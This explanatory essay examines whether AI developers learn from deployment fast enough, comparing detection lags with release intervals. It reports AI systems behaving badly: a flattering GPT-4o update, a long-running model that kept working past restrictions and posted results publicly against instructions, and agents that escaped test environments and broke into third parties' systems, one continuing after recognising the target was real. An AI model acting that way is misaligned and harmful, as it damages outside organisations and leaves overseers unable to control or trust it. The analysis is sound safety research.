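# Delayed feedback and learning from deployment in AI safety

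## What does learning from deployment assume about time?

In iterative deployment, a developer releases an AI model, watches how people use it, fixes what goes wrong, and applies what it learned to make the next, more capable model safer. Several AI developers treat this as part of their safety method. OpenAI has explained its reasons for doing so in public statements going back to 2019.

Learning from deployment takes time. Somebody has to use the model, come to harm and trace the harm to the model before the developer can learn anything from it. Some harms show within minutes and others may take years, while developers now release new models every few weeks or months.

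### From GPT-2 to the "continuous world"

The practice began with GPT-2, a language model (a program that writes by predicting the next word of a text) that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described a version with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The company withheld this version for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale, and released one with 124 million parameters instead. It called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again after six months. In May it added an update introducing "staged release", which meant publishing a family of models over time so that people could study each one and "evaluate the impacts of release after each stage". OpenAI released models with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion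 in November, so each stage lasted about three months.

OpenAI and its research partners used the gaps between releases for experiments. In one cohort, 72% of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Programs for detecting machine-written text reached an accuracy in the low to mid-90s, but OpenAI thought practical use would need at least 99.9%. In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change the plan. This condition illustrates learning from deployment, in which people's use of one model produces evidence that can change or stop the next release.

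Readers gave the full GPT-2 model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the previous model's 6.72. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" after nine months, but admitted that it could not be aware of all threats. Nine months is long enough to find out whether spammers take up a new tool quickly, but too short to reveal a harm that needs two years to develop. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay looking back on the episode by Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February announcement while at OpenAI. Clark compared forecasts of AI risk to bets on financial markets, where a person may be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the date right.

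Others have described the time between stages as the purpose of staged release. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, notes that nobody has standardised the length of a stage, and that substantial research on a system's social effects takes "multiple weeks, months, and sometimes years". A stage can also end early. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but somebody leaked the model's weights (the file of trained parameters) 12 days later.

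In 2020, OpenAI offered its next models through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model running on the company's own machines. One reason it gave was that it could adjust access if harmful uses appeared, which no developer can do once copies of an open-source model are in circulation. GPT-2's staged release had let OpenAI learn before the next stage, and the API also let it correct a model already in use.

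OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes the routine the company had in place by March 2022: risk analysis before release, a small private beta, pilots of new uses with a few customers, monitoring of usage, and reviews after incidents. Staff had prepared mainly for risks such as political disinformation, but they caught hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the roleplaying of racist fantasies. They had also capped output length because they regarded long texts as the danger, but a pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on policy violations.

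This is good evidence that developers learn things from deployment that they miss when they study a system in advance, though it comes from the developer. The examples all concern misuse that a reviewer can spot in an output or an account. OpenAI was much less confident about slower and more diffuse effects. It found social impact at the scale of its API harder to measure than the quality of single outputs, and wrote that its internal studies "often raised more questions than answers". It could name local effects on copywriters' work but had no good understanding of the net effect on jobs.

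OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) turned the routine of learning from deployment into a strategy for reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wanted "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", and it wanted to deploy weaker systems first to minimise situations in which developers have only one chance to get things right. It said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted.

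OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, is the fullest statement of the theory. It contrasts two pictures of progress. In a "discontinuous world", AGI arrives in one leap, and developers can only practise for that moment by treating today's systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant. In a "continuous world", AGI is one point in a series of ever more useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI said that it had moved from the first view to the second, and gave its handling of GPT-2 as an example of the first. It also cautioned that lessons from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later systems.

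Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a co-author of the 2019 announcement, objected to this account of GPT-2. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his posts. Brundage wrote that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which made the release an early case of iterative deployment. He said none of the caution depended on a belief that AGI would come suddenly.

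The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage's account, since the May update and the August plan both make each release depend on what people learn from the previous one. They also show that the stages were something of an afterthought, because the February announcement contained no schedule for releasing the full model, and MIT Technology Review reported that August that OpenAI had revised its stance in May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since given an account closer to Brundage's. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but says it led the company to discover iterative deployment.

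Brundage also complained that the 2025 statement set up a burden of proof under which a developer needs "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before it acts, and otherwise keeps shipping. This complaint matters more for slow harms, because evidence of a long-delayed harm cannot meet that standard while there is still time to prevent most of it.

### The loop and its deadline

Learning from deployment is a loop of seven steps. The developer releases a model. People are exposed to it by using it. Some of them are harmed. Somebody reports the harm to the company, a doctor, a court or a newspaper. Somebody recognises that the system caused the harm, which often takes more than a report, because a report may show only that a person who used a chatbot is unwell. The developer then makes a fix by retraining the model, filtering its outputs or restricting who may use it. Finally, it releases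 the next model, which incorporates what it learned.

Four lengths of time describe how fast the loop turns:

- The release interval is the time between one model release and the next by the same developer.
- The detection lag is the time from the start of exposure to a harmful system until somebody recognises the harm as caused by it.
- Latency is the part of the detection lag that passes between exposure and the harm itself. Monitoring cannot shorten it, because until it is over there is no harm to find.
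- The recognition delay is the rest of the detection lag, from the harm to its recognition. Monitoring can shorten it.

OpenAI's argument for the continuous world assumes that developers learn from the current system how to make the next, stronger one safe before they release it. If the lesson comes after that release, gradual progress has not helped with that particular harm. The March 2025 statement gives no duration for any step in this feedback loop. Altman writes that society and technology "co-evolve, and that requires time", but he does not say how much.

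An illustration with invented figures shows what is at stake. Suppose a harm appears 12 months after people begin using a model, researchers need another 12 months to recognise the model as the cause, and the developer needs 2 months to make a fix. The detection lag is 24 months, and the correction arrives in month 26. If the developer releases a model every 2 months, models come out in months 0, 2, 4 and so on up to month 24. That makes 13 releases before the developer corrects the first, and all 13 carry the flaw if each model inherits it from the last. In general, with latency *L*, recognition delay *R*, fixing time *F* and release interval *T*, the number of flawed releases is

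(*L* + *R* + *F*) / *T*,

rounded up to a whole number.

Even if monitoring were perfect and *R* fell to zero, the correction would arrive in month 14, after 7 flawed releases, and better monitoring could not lower that number further. For the correction to arrive before the next release, the developer would have to wait 26 months between releases, or 14 with perfect monitoring. By contrast, if a harm appears on the first day and staff trace it within a week and fix it within another two, the correction arrives more than a month before the next release.

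The correction in month 26 may not end the damage either. If the harm comes from past exposure, someone who started using a flawed model in month 25 can still be harmed in month 37.

The count of 13 releases does not by itself measure how far the technology has moved. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often, with minor changes each time. Small steps make it more likely that a lesson from one model applies to the next, but they don't help with a harm that takes a long time to appear. If a developer halves both the interval and the size of each step, it releases 26 flawed models in the example instead of 13, and the gap in capability between the first model and the one in use at month 26 stays roughly the same. The important measure is how much more capable and more widely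 used the systems become during the lag. Trager doubted that OpenAI's changes would stay minor, since some new systems could differ a great deal from their predecessors.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, draws the same conclusion from the pace of progress. He supports iterative deployment for now, provided that developers take proper precautions and use it partly "to figure out when to stop". But he thinks that AI capabilities are growing exponentially and that a developer that waits until it can observe impacts will respond too late. The strength of this objection depends on the lag. If the lag is two weeks, the developer's current system will still be close to the one it has learned about, even with fast exponential growth.

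The lag may also lengthen as systems improve, because problems take longer to recognize when systems are harder to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI discussed AI that could automate the research behind its own successors. It wrote that it could not assume safety progress would keep pace, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

### Collingridge and Wentworth

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general form of this difficulty, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, society can change it easily but does not yet know what its effects will be. Later the effects are clear, but firms, workers and habits have come to depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

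The arithmetic above assumed that a fix always takes 2 months, but if Collingridge is right, that time, *F*, grows while everybody waits for evidence. Releasing a model through an API partly addresses this problem, because the developer remains technically able to change or withdraw the model at any time. It is still unclear whether customers who have built their work around the model would let the developer do so, or what would be lost if they did.

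John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), applied similar reasoning to AI in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He describes ordinary engineering as a loop of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong, and repeating until it works. He argues that people will probably fix the problems this loop can handle, so those who want to reduce the risk of catastrophe should concentrate on the cases where it fails.

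One of Wentworth's cases is leaded gasoline. It solved a real problem by making engines run more smoothly, but its harms were not obvious and took a long time to appear. Laboratory trials could not have revealed them, because a test would have had to run for decades at large scale. In his telling, the public use of the fuel became that test. Wentworth considers the objection that anything able to threaten humanity would be more conspicuous than lead. He answers that a technology could make people less intelligent or more aggressive over years or decades, as lead did, and leave them less able to deal with whatever came next. He does not present this scenario as likely. The leaded gasoline case shows that a product can pass every short test and still do great harm, but it does not show that AI systems have such effects.

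A commenter on the post objected that Wentworth treats iterative design as either working or failing, when it can work to varying degrees. Wentworth replied that the cases in between are rare, because ordinary commerce will fix the easy problems anyway and extra iteration will seldom make the difference on the hard ones. For delay, at least, the commenter has the stronger argument. A feedback loop that takes 26 months still corrects the fourteenth model, which is useful if the first 13 did limited damage.

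### Delay and the other ways the loop can fail

Critics of iterative deployment often have other failures in mind, and more time would not fix all of them. Wentworth's main example is about hidden problems. A software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, and they respond by writing programs that fail silently. The dashboard improves, but customers are no better off. He argues that training a model on human ratings of its behaviour has the same effect, because it rewards the model wherever raters overlook a mistake. In his account, the feedback loop breaks at the step where developers should see what goes wrong. A model that behaved well in order to deceive its overseers would break the loop at the same step. Doubling the time between releases would not help in either case, because the evidence the developer is waiting for may never appear.

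Learning from deployment also requires surviving the first failure. Wentworth mentions that capability might jump suddenly, in which case the first system after the jump would have to be right on the first try. The harm might be obvious within hours, but nobody would be able to try again. OpenAI's policy of starting with weaker systems directly addresses this danger, and is reasonable as long as the jumps stay small.

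When delay is the only problem, the harm becomes visible late, but people survive it and the developer knows how to fix it. In practice, delay sometimes overlaps with other problems. Wentworth discusses leaded gasoline as a case of not knowing what to look for, and when nobody is asking the right question, the recognition delay can continue long after the latency period ends. Delay can also lead to the fatal case if a flaw that was tolerable in a weak model passes unnoticed into a much stronger one. But when a harm is merely slow to appear, a longer interval between releases gives the developer a chance to learn of it before releasing the next model.

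## When does learning from deployment work?

OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 is the clearest case of a developer quickly correcting a released model. Everybody was back on the old version five days after the first users received the flawed one. In July 2026 OpenAI described a second success, with a model that only its staff were using. In other incidents from 2026, AI developers took months to notice failures that had happened in an instant and left records on the companies' own machines.

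### The flattering update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company kept retraining it to adjust its personality and make it more helpful, and had released five major updates since May 2024. Part of this training is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the developer scores them on several measures called reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. These measures include whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight the developer gives each one shapes how the model behaves.

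The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering people and agreeing with them to please them). The button clicks probably made this worse, because people sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

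Before launch, OpenAI scored the update on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like the update. Expert testers also talked to the model, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of these checks measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while and OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good scores and A/B results, and decided to launch the update.

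The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the rollback followed widespread complaints about flattery, including cases where the model supported delusions and destructive ideas.

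Latency was close to zero, recognition took about three days, and the fix took two more. Major updates to GPT-4o had averaged about ten weeks apart, so the correction arrived well before the next one was likely.

The fault was easy to recognize for several reasons. Anyone could see it in a single reply, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, also had a section against sycophancy, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback. It probably helped that the change was sudden, since users could compare the model with the one they had talked to the week before. If GPT-4o had become slightly more flattering with each of five updates, fewer people might have complained.

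OpenAI then changed its release process. It said that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, would now block a launch even when the only evidence was a rough measure or a tester's judgement. It began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-deployment checks, planned an early trial for volunteers, and promised to announce small updates and their known limitations. Willison (2025) had found the company's first explanation thin, but compared the later one to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails.

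It is less clear how much credit deployment deserves. Some testers had sensed the problem before launch, and OpenAI could have written a sycophancy test at any time, since its own rules already identified sycophancy as a fault. The release added evidence strong enough to outweigh the favourable test results. Those results came partly from users, whose reactions in the A/B test helped get the model approved. Users' clicks had also helped produce the flaw.

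OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is sensible but slower, because a developer has to wait months to find out whether users are still satisfied. The five-day correction dealt with the model's manner, but the effects of flattering chatbots on people who use them for months take far longer to appear.

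### A model that worked for too long without stopping

The second case comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). OpenAI had built a general-purpose model to work by itself for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI at first allowed only limited, monitored use inside the company.

During that use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's evaluations had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. Once it posted a result on a public site, although its instructions were to share it only on the company's internal chat. In another task it took steps that could each look acceptable but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI explains that many safety controls check one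 action at a time, which is no longer enough when a model works for hours or days.

OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures it had seen. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause the work until the user has looked at it. To check these measures, staff replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access several weeks before publishing the account, and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in that time.

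In some ways, this case supports iterative deployment better than the GPT-4o case does. Few people were exposed, the failures were new to the developer, and the developer used what it learned to improve its tests as well as the model. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers therefore need to start with limited use and be able to pause it.

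OpenAI gives no dates for the failures or the pause, so outsiders cannot calculate how long OpenAI took to recognize the failures. It also gives no figures for the replay test, and catching known failures does not show how well the monitor would catch new ones.

A pause also could not undo everything. The model had posted an improved method for a public contest in training small language models. OpenAI quickly withdrew it, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record submissions credit the method, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This did no harm, but something dangerous would have spread the same way.

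OpenAI was also running its models in settings other than limited internal use. On 21 July, a day after publishing this account, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The disclosure prompted developers to search their own records, and they found older incidents.

### Acute incidents that took months to find

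In each incident below, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser) gained unauthorised access to somebody else's system during training or testing. All dates are in 2026.

| Incident | Event | Developer learns of it | Affected organisations told | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: systems of three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of three reached) | 30 July |
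| Google: systems of three companies | May | End of July | Date not given | 18 September |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI: New South Wales parks service | June (believed) | 29 September | 1 October | 2 October |

Anthropic's dates come from its own *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). For the Medicare portal, IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that places the event in June and its discovery in mid-August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave the same account to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October. It dates the access to 18 June and the notification to 10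 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises government documents showing that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system* puts the discovery one day earlier and is the source for the September and October dates for the parks service.

Google's dates are less precise. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Irregular, the security firm running the tests, told Google about the breaches at the end of July. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed them on a Friday in September, after the Wall Street Journal revealed them.

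OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover the Medicare incident and three to four months to discover the one at the parks service. Anthropic took at least 12 weeks to discover its earliest incident, and Google took two to three months. The whole lag was recognition delay rather than latency, because the harm was complete once an agent had entered a system without permission.

The affected organisations did not raise the alarm. Anthropic managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Australian government systems also failed to detect the Medicare breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

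The developers had the records but had not searched them for this kind of behaviour. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and by the next day had identified all three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The evidence had been available for months. OpenAI had far more to search. Information Age describes a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which may explain why OpenAI found the Medicare incident in August and the parks incident only at the end of September.

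Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about whether the test machines could reach the internet. Anthropic's delay also let this mistake affect tests of three different models. The oldest, Claude Opus 4.7, continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. It also cannot have used these incidents to teach the newest model to stop, because it had not yet found them.

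Disclosure has its own delays, which are a poor measure of how quickly a developer detects a problem. Anthropic published within a week of its discovery. OpenAI waited about four weeks to tell Australia, a gap it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then emailed an inbox that the responsible agency, Services Australia, checked once a day. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Until OpenAI wrote, the agency had no reason to look for the vulnerability.

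Investigating first did not produce a complete account either. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its later public statement lists credentials among what the model retrieved. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI gave the parks service notice after two days.

Google told the three companies but made no public announcement, on the grounds that its model had done no damage. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular had already told every affected laboratory about the problem in late July, so other developers probably lost little from Google's decision. Laboratories that did not use Irregular would have had to learn of the problem from the public disclosures by Anthropic and others.

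An outsider who sees only the disclosure date can easily overestimate how long detection took. In early September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents were responsible and that it had not disclosed the episode. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had evidently recognized the problem earlier, but nobody outside the company could tell when.

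OpenAI published a framework for reporting such behaviour on 16 September. It puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice to follow as soon as possible. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* points out that the first six reports did not include the Medicare incident, although OpenAI had known about it for a month.

These incidents show that a short latency and complete records are not enough if nobody checks the records. They don't prove that developers overlook harms from their public products for months, because the agents were running in training or tests, often without the safeguards of a released model. Anthropic believes that its public safeguards would have blocked what its models did.

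OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, expanded its monitoring and paused some training. It says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. If so, the time taken to recognize such an incident could fall from eight weeks to hours. The claim is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own and concerns an incident whose details the company already knew. The parks incident is not evidence against it, because that access apparently also took place in June, before the changes.

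### The conditions for fast correction

In both of OpenAI's successes, the failure was visible to someone who was looking. ChatGPT's users could recognise flattery, and the staff using the long-running model were watching for unwanted behaviour. Visibility also depends on whether anyone is looking. An agent's break-in was easy to see in the transcript, but it stayed hidden until someone read it. Harms that leave no trace in any single output are harder to detect, because a reviewer could read every conversation and still not find them.

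The failures also appeared soon after use began. A short delay limits how many people are exposed and makes the cause easier to guess. When complaints begin within days of an update, the update is the likely cause. If the complaints had begun in the autumn of 2025, OpenAI would have had to consider everything else that had changed since April, in its models and in its users' lives.

It also helped that the developer could tie the failure to one version. OpenAI had combined several changes in the GPT-4o update and could say only that each "may have played a part", but it could remove the fault without knowing the cause, by withdrawing the update. A harm that builds up through a year of conversations can't be tied to one version. Somebody who used ChatGPT from May 2024 to April 2025 talked to at least five versions of GPT-4o, and withdrawing the last would not have removed the influence of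 the others.

Finally, OpenAI could withdraw a model after deploying it, because the models ran on its own machines. It could replace one version for every user within a day or suspend its employees' access to another. The posted contest method shows the limit of this power, since withdrawing a model doesn't remove what people have already copied from it.

Rollback also requires an earlier version without the flaw. OpenAI had one in April 2025 because it recognised the flaw before the next update. If several releases share the flaw, the developer has to either go back to a much older and less capable model or keep the flawed one deployed while it develops a fix.

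## How often are models replaced?

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released a new general-purpose model about every three or four weeks. In 2024, they typically did so every two to three and a half months. These figures are only a rough guide to what users experience, because developers also change their products between releases and keep old models in service long after releasing new ones.

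### Counting releases

The dates below come mainly from logs that developers publish for programmers who use their models: OpenAI's *Changelog*, Google's Gemini release notes, and, for November 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The Anthropic dates, and OpenAI's for 2023 and November 2026, come from endoflife.date, a community-run site that tracks when software and AI models are released and retired.

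A release here means a date on which a developer first offered a general-purpose language model under a new name or version number. Models that came out on the same day count as one release. A preview and its finished version also count as one, dated from the preview, so OpenAI's o1 dates from September 2024. The count leaves out open-weight models, chat-only versions, "pro" versions that give an existing model more computing power, and models specialised for images, speech, coding, security or biology.

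| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (1 Mar), GPT-4 (14 Mar), GPT-4 Turbo (6 Nov) | 1 (14 Mar), Instant 1.1 (31 Mar), 1.3 (18 Apr), 2 (11 Jul), Instant 1.2 (9 Aug), 2.1 (21 Nov) | Pro (13 Dec) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (13 May), GPT-4o mini (18 Jul), o1 (12 Sep) | Opus 3 and Sonnet 3 (4 Mar), Haiku 3 (13 Mar), Sonnet 3.5 (21 Jun), Haiku 3.5 (22 Oct) | 1.5 Pro (9 Apr), 1.5 Flash (10 May), 1.5 Flash-8B (27 Aug), 2.0 Flash (11 Dec) |
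| 2025 | o3-mini (31 Jan), GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), GPT-4.1 (14 Apr), o3 and o4-mini (16 Apr), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (13 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | Sonnet 3.7 (24 Feb), Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Haiku 4.5 (15 Oct), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | 2.0 Pro and 2.0 Flash-Lite (5 Feb), 2.5 Pro (25 Mar), 2.5 Flash (17 Apr), 2.5 Flash-Lite (17 Jun), 3 Pro (18 Nov), 3 Flash (17 Dec) |
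| 2026, to 18 Nov | GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.4 mini and nano (17 Mar), GPT-5.5 (24 Apr), GPT-5.6 (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22 Sep), GPT-6.1 Sol (29 Sep), GPT-6.1 Terra (26 Oct), GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17 Nov) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Sonnet 4.6 (17 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun), Sonnet 5 (30 Jun), Opus 5 (24 Jul), Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), Opus 5.5 (22 Sep), Sonnet 5.5 (28 Sep), Haiku 5.5 (7 Oct), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), 3.1 Flash-Lite (3 Mar), 3.5 Flash (19 May), 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite (21 Jul), 3.7 Flash (13 Aug), 3.8 Flash (2 Sep), 4 Argon (13 Oct), 4 Carbon (10 Nov), 4 Hydrogen (12 Nov), 4 Neon (18 Nov) |

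The next table gives the median interval in days, with the number of intervals in brackets. Each interval is counted in the year it ended.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 18 Nov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 125 (2) | 66 (3) | 46 (7) | 27 (9) |
| Anthropic | 29 (5) | 102 (4) | 65 (6) | 22.5 (12) |
| Google | none | 107.5 (4) | 52 (6) | 25.5 (10) |

The 2023 figures are weak. OpenAI's is based on only two intervals, of 13 and 237 days, and Anthropic's is short because the company released several small early updates, including two to Claude Instant, its cheaper model. From 2024 to 2026, the median interval fell by more than half at OpenAI and by about three quarters at Anthropic and Google.

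The choice of what to count barely changes the 2026 result. Adding OpenAI's separately numbered chat and coding versions would lower its median from 27 days to about 25. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an Indian newspaper article, counts 44 individual models, rather than dates, from these three companies and Meta for the year up to 18 November.

### New models and new generations

Developers sometimes release several models from one family in quick succession, so a new model is not always the successor of the one before it. Google, for example, released Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon within nine days in November 2026. It cannot have learned much from the public's use of Carbon before it released Hydrogen two days later. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships within ten days that month. Many of the gaps used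 to calculate the median of three or four weeks are therefore gaps between models in the same range.

Within a single line of models, a successor typically arrives after about 6 to 11 weeks. Anthropic released five new versions of Opus in 2026, at intervals of 42 to 73 days, with a median of 60. OpenAI's most capable general model went from GPT-5.2 through 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 to GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra, with a median interval of 75 days. Google's Flash line has a median of 43 days, but its pace varied widely during the year. Gemini 3.5 Flash arrived five months after 3 Flash, while 3.8 Flash arrived 20 days after 3.7.

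Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, reached a similar figure by a different method. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Epoch researcher Jaeho Lee found the top-scoring model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had held the top position for about a year before that, and the next-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

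Lee's figure measures competition across the whole industry, so it helps show how long the most capable publicly available model keeps its lead, but not how long a developer has to learn from its own model. A company might lose the lead to a rival after two weeks and release nothing itself for another two months.

Epoch's index also measures progress in a way that doesn't depend on how developers divide their work into releases. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would rise by about 28 points during a two-year detection lag, more than six times o3's gain of about 4.4 points over o1, which came out four months earlier.

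### Changes between releases

The release interval overstates how long a product stays the same. OpenAI lets programmers try the model currently used in ChatGPT under the name "chat-latest". In 2026 it updated that model on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October, and none of these dates matches an OpenAI release in the table above. OpenAI recorded the updates in a log for programmers but did not describe what changed, and most ChatGPT users have no reason to read that log. Users often get even less information, since a developer can make changes without announcing them.

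Repairs also change models that people are already using. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault that had made them worse at understanding images. It advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI had fixed a smaller image fault in GPT-5.4 in March, eight days after that model's release.

Providers sometimes change the model behind a name without changing the name. On 8 October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash. In March, it had redirected requests for Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro. A company whose software still requested the old model would receive answers from the new one, and its customers might never know that the model had changed.

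Developers can also change a product without changing the model. OpenAI first responded to the flattering version of GPT-4o by changing its system prompt. Adding memory, which lets a chatbot draw on a person's earlier conversations, may matter more for slow harms because it changes the experience of using the chatbot for months. Such changes do not appear in a list of model releases, and frequent changes of any kind make it harder to trace a harm that appears late to one version.

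The median interval between all these changes must be shorter than the interval between releases, but people outside the companies cannot calculate it because they do not have a complete list of the changes.

### How long old models stay in service

People are still exposed to a model after its successor is released, because many companies build products on it through the developer's API and keep using it until the developer turns it off. The service lives below are measured from launch to retirement and rounded to whole months.

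| Model | Launch | End of service | Service life |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (API) | 14 Mar 2023 | 23 Oct 2026 | 43 months |
| GPT-4o (ChatGPT) | 13 May 2024 | 13 Feb 2026 | 21 months |
| GPT-4o (API) | 13 May 2024 | 14 Jan 2027 (planned) | 32 months |
| GPT-5 (ChatGPT) | 7 Aug 2025 | 13 Feb 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-5 (API) | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 (planned) | 16 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | 4 Mar 2024 | 5 Jan 2026 | 22 months |
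| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 12 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 1 Jun 2026 | 16 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 18 Nov 2025 | 9 Mar 2026 | 4 months |

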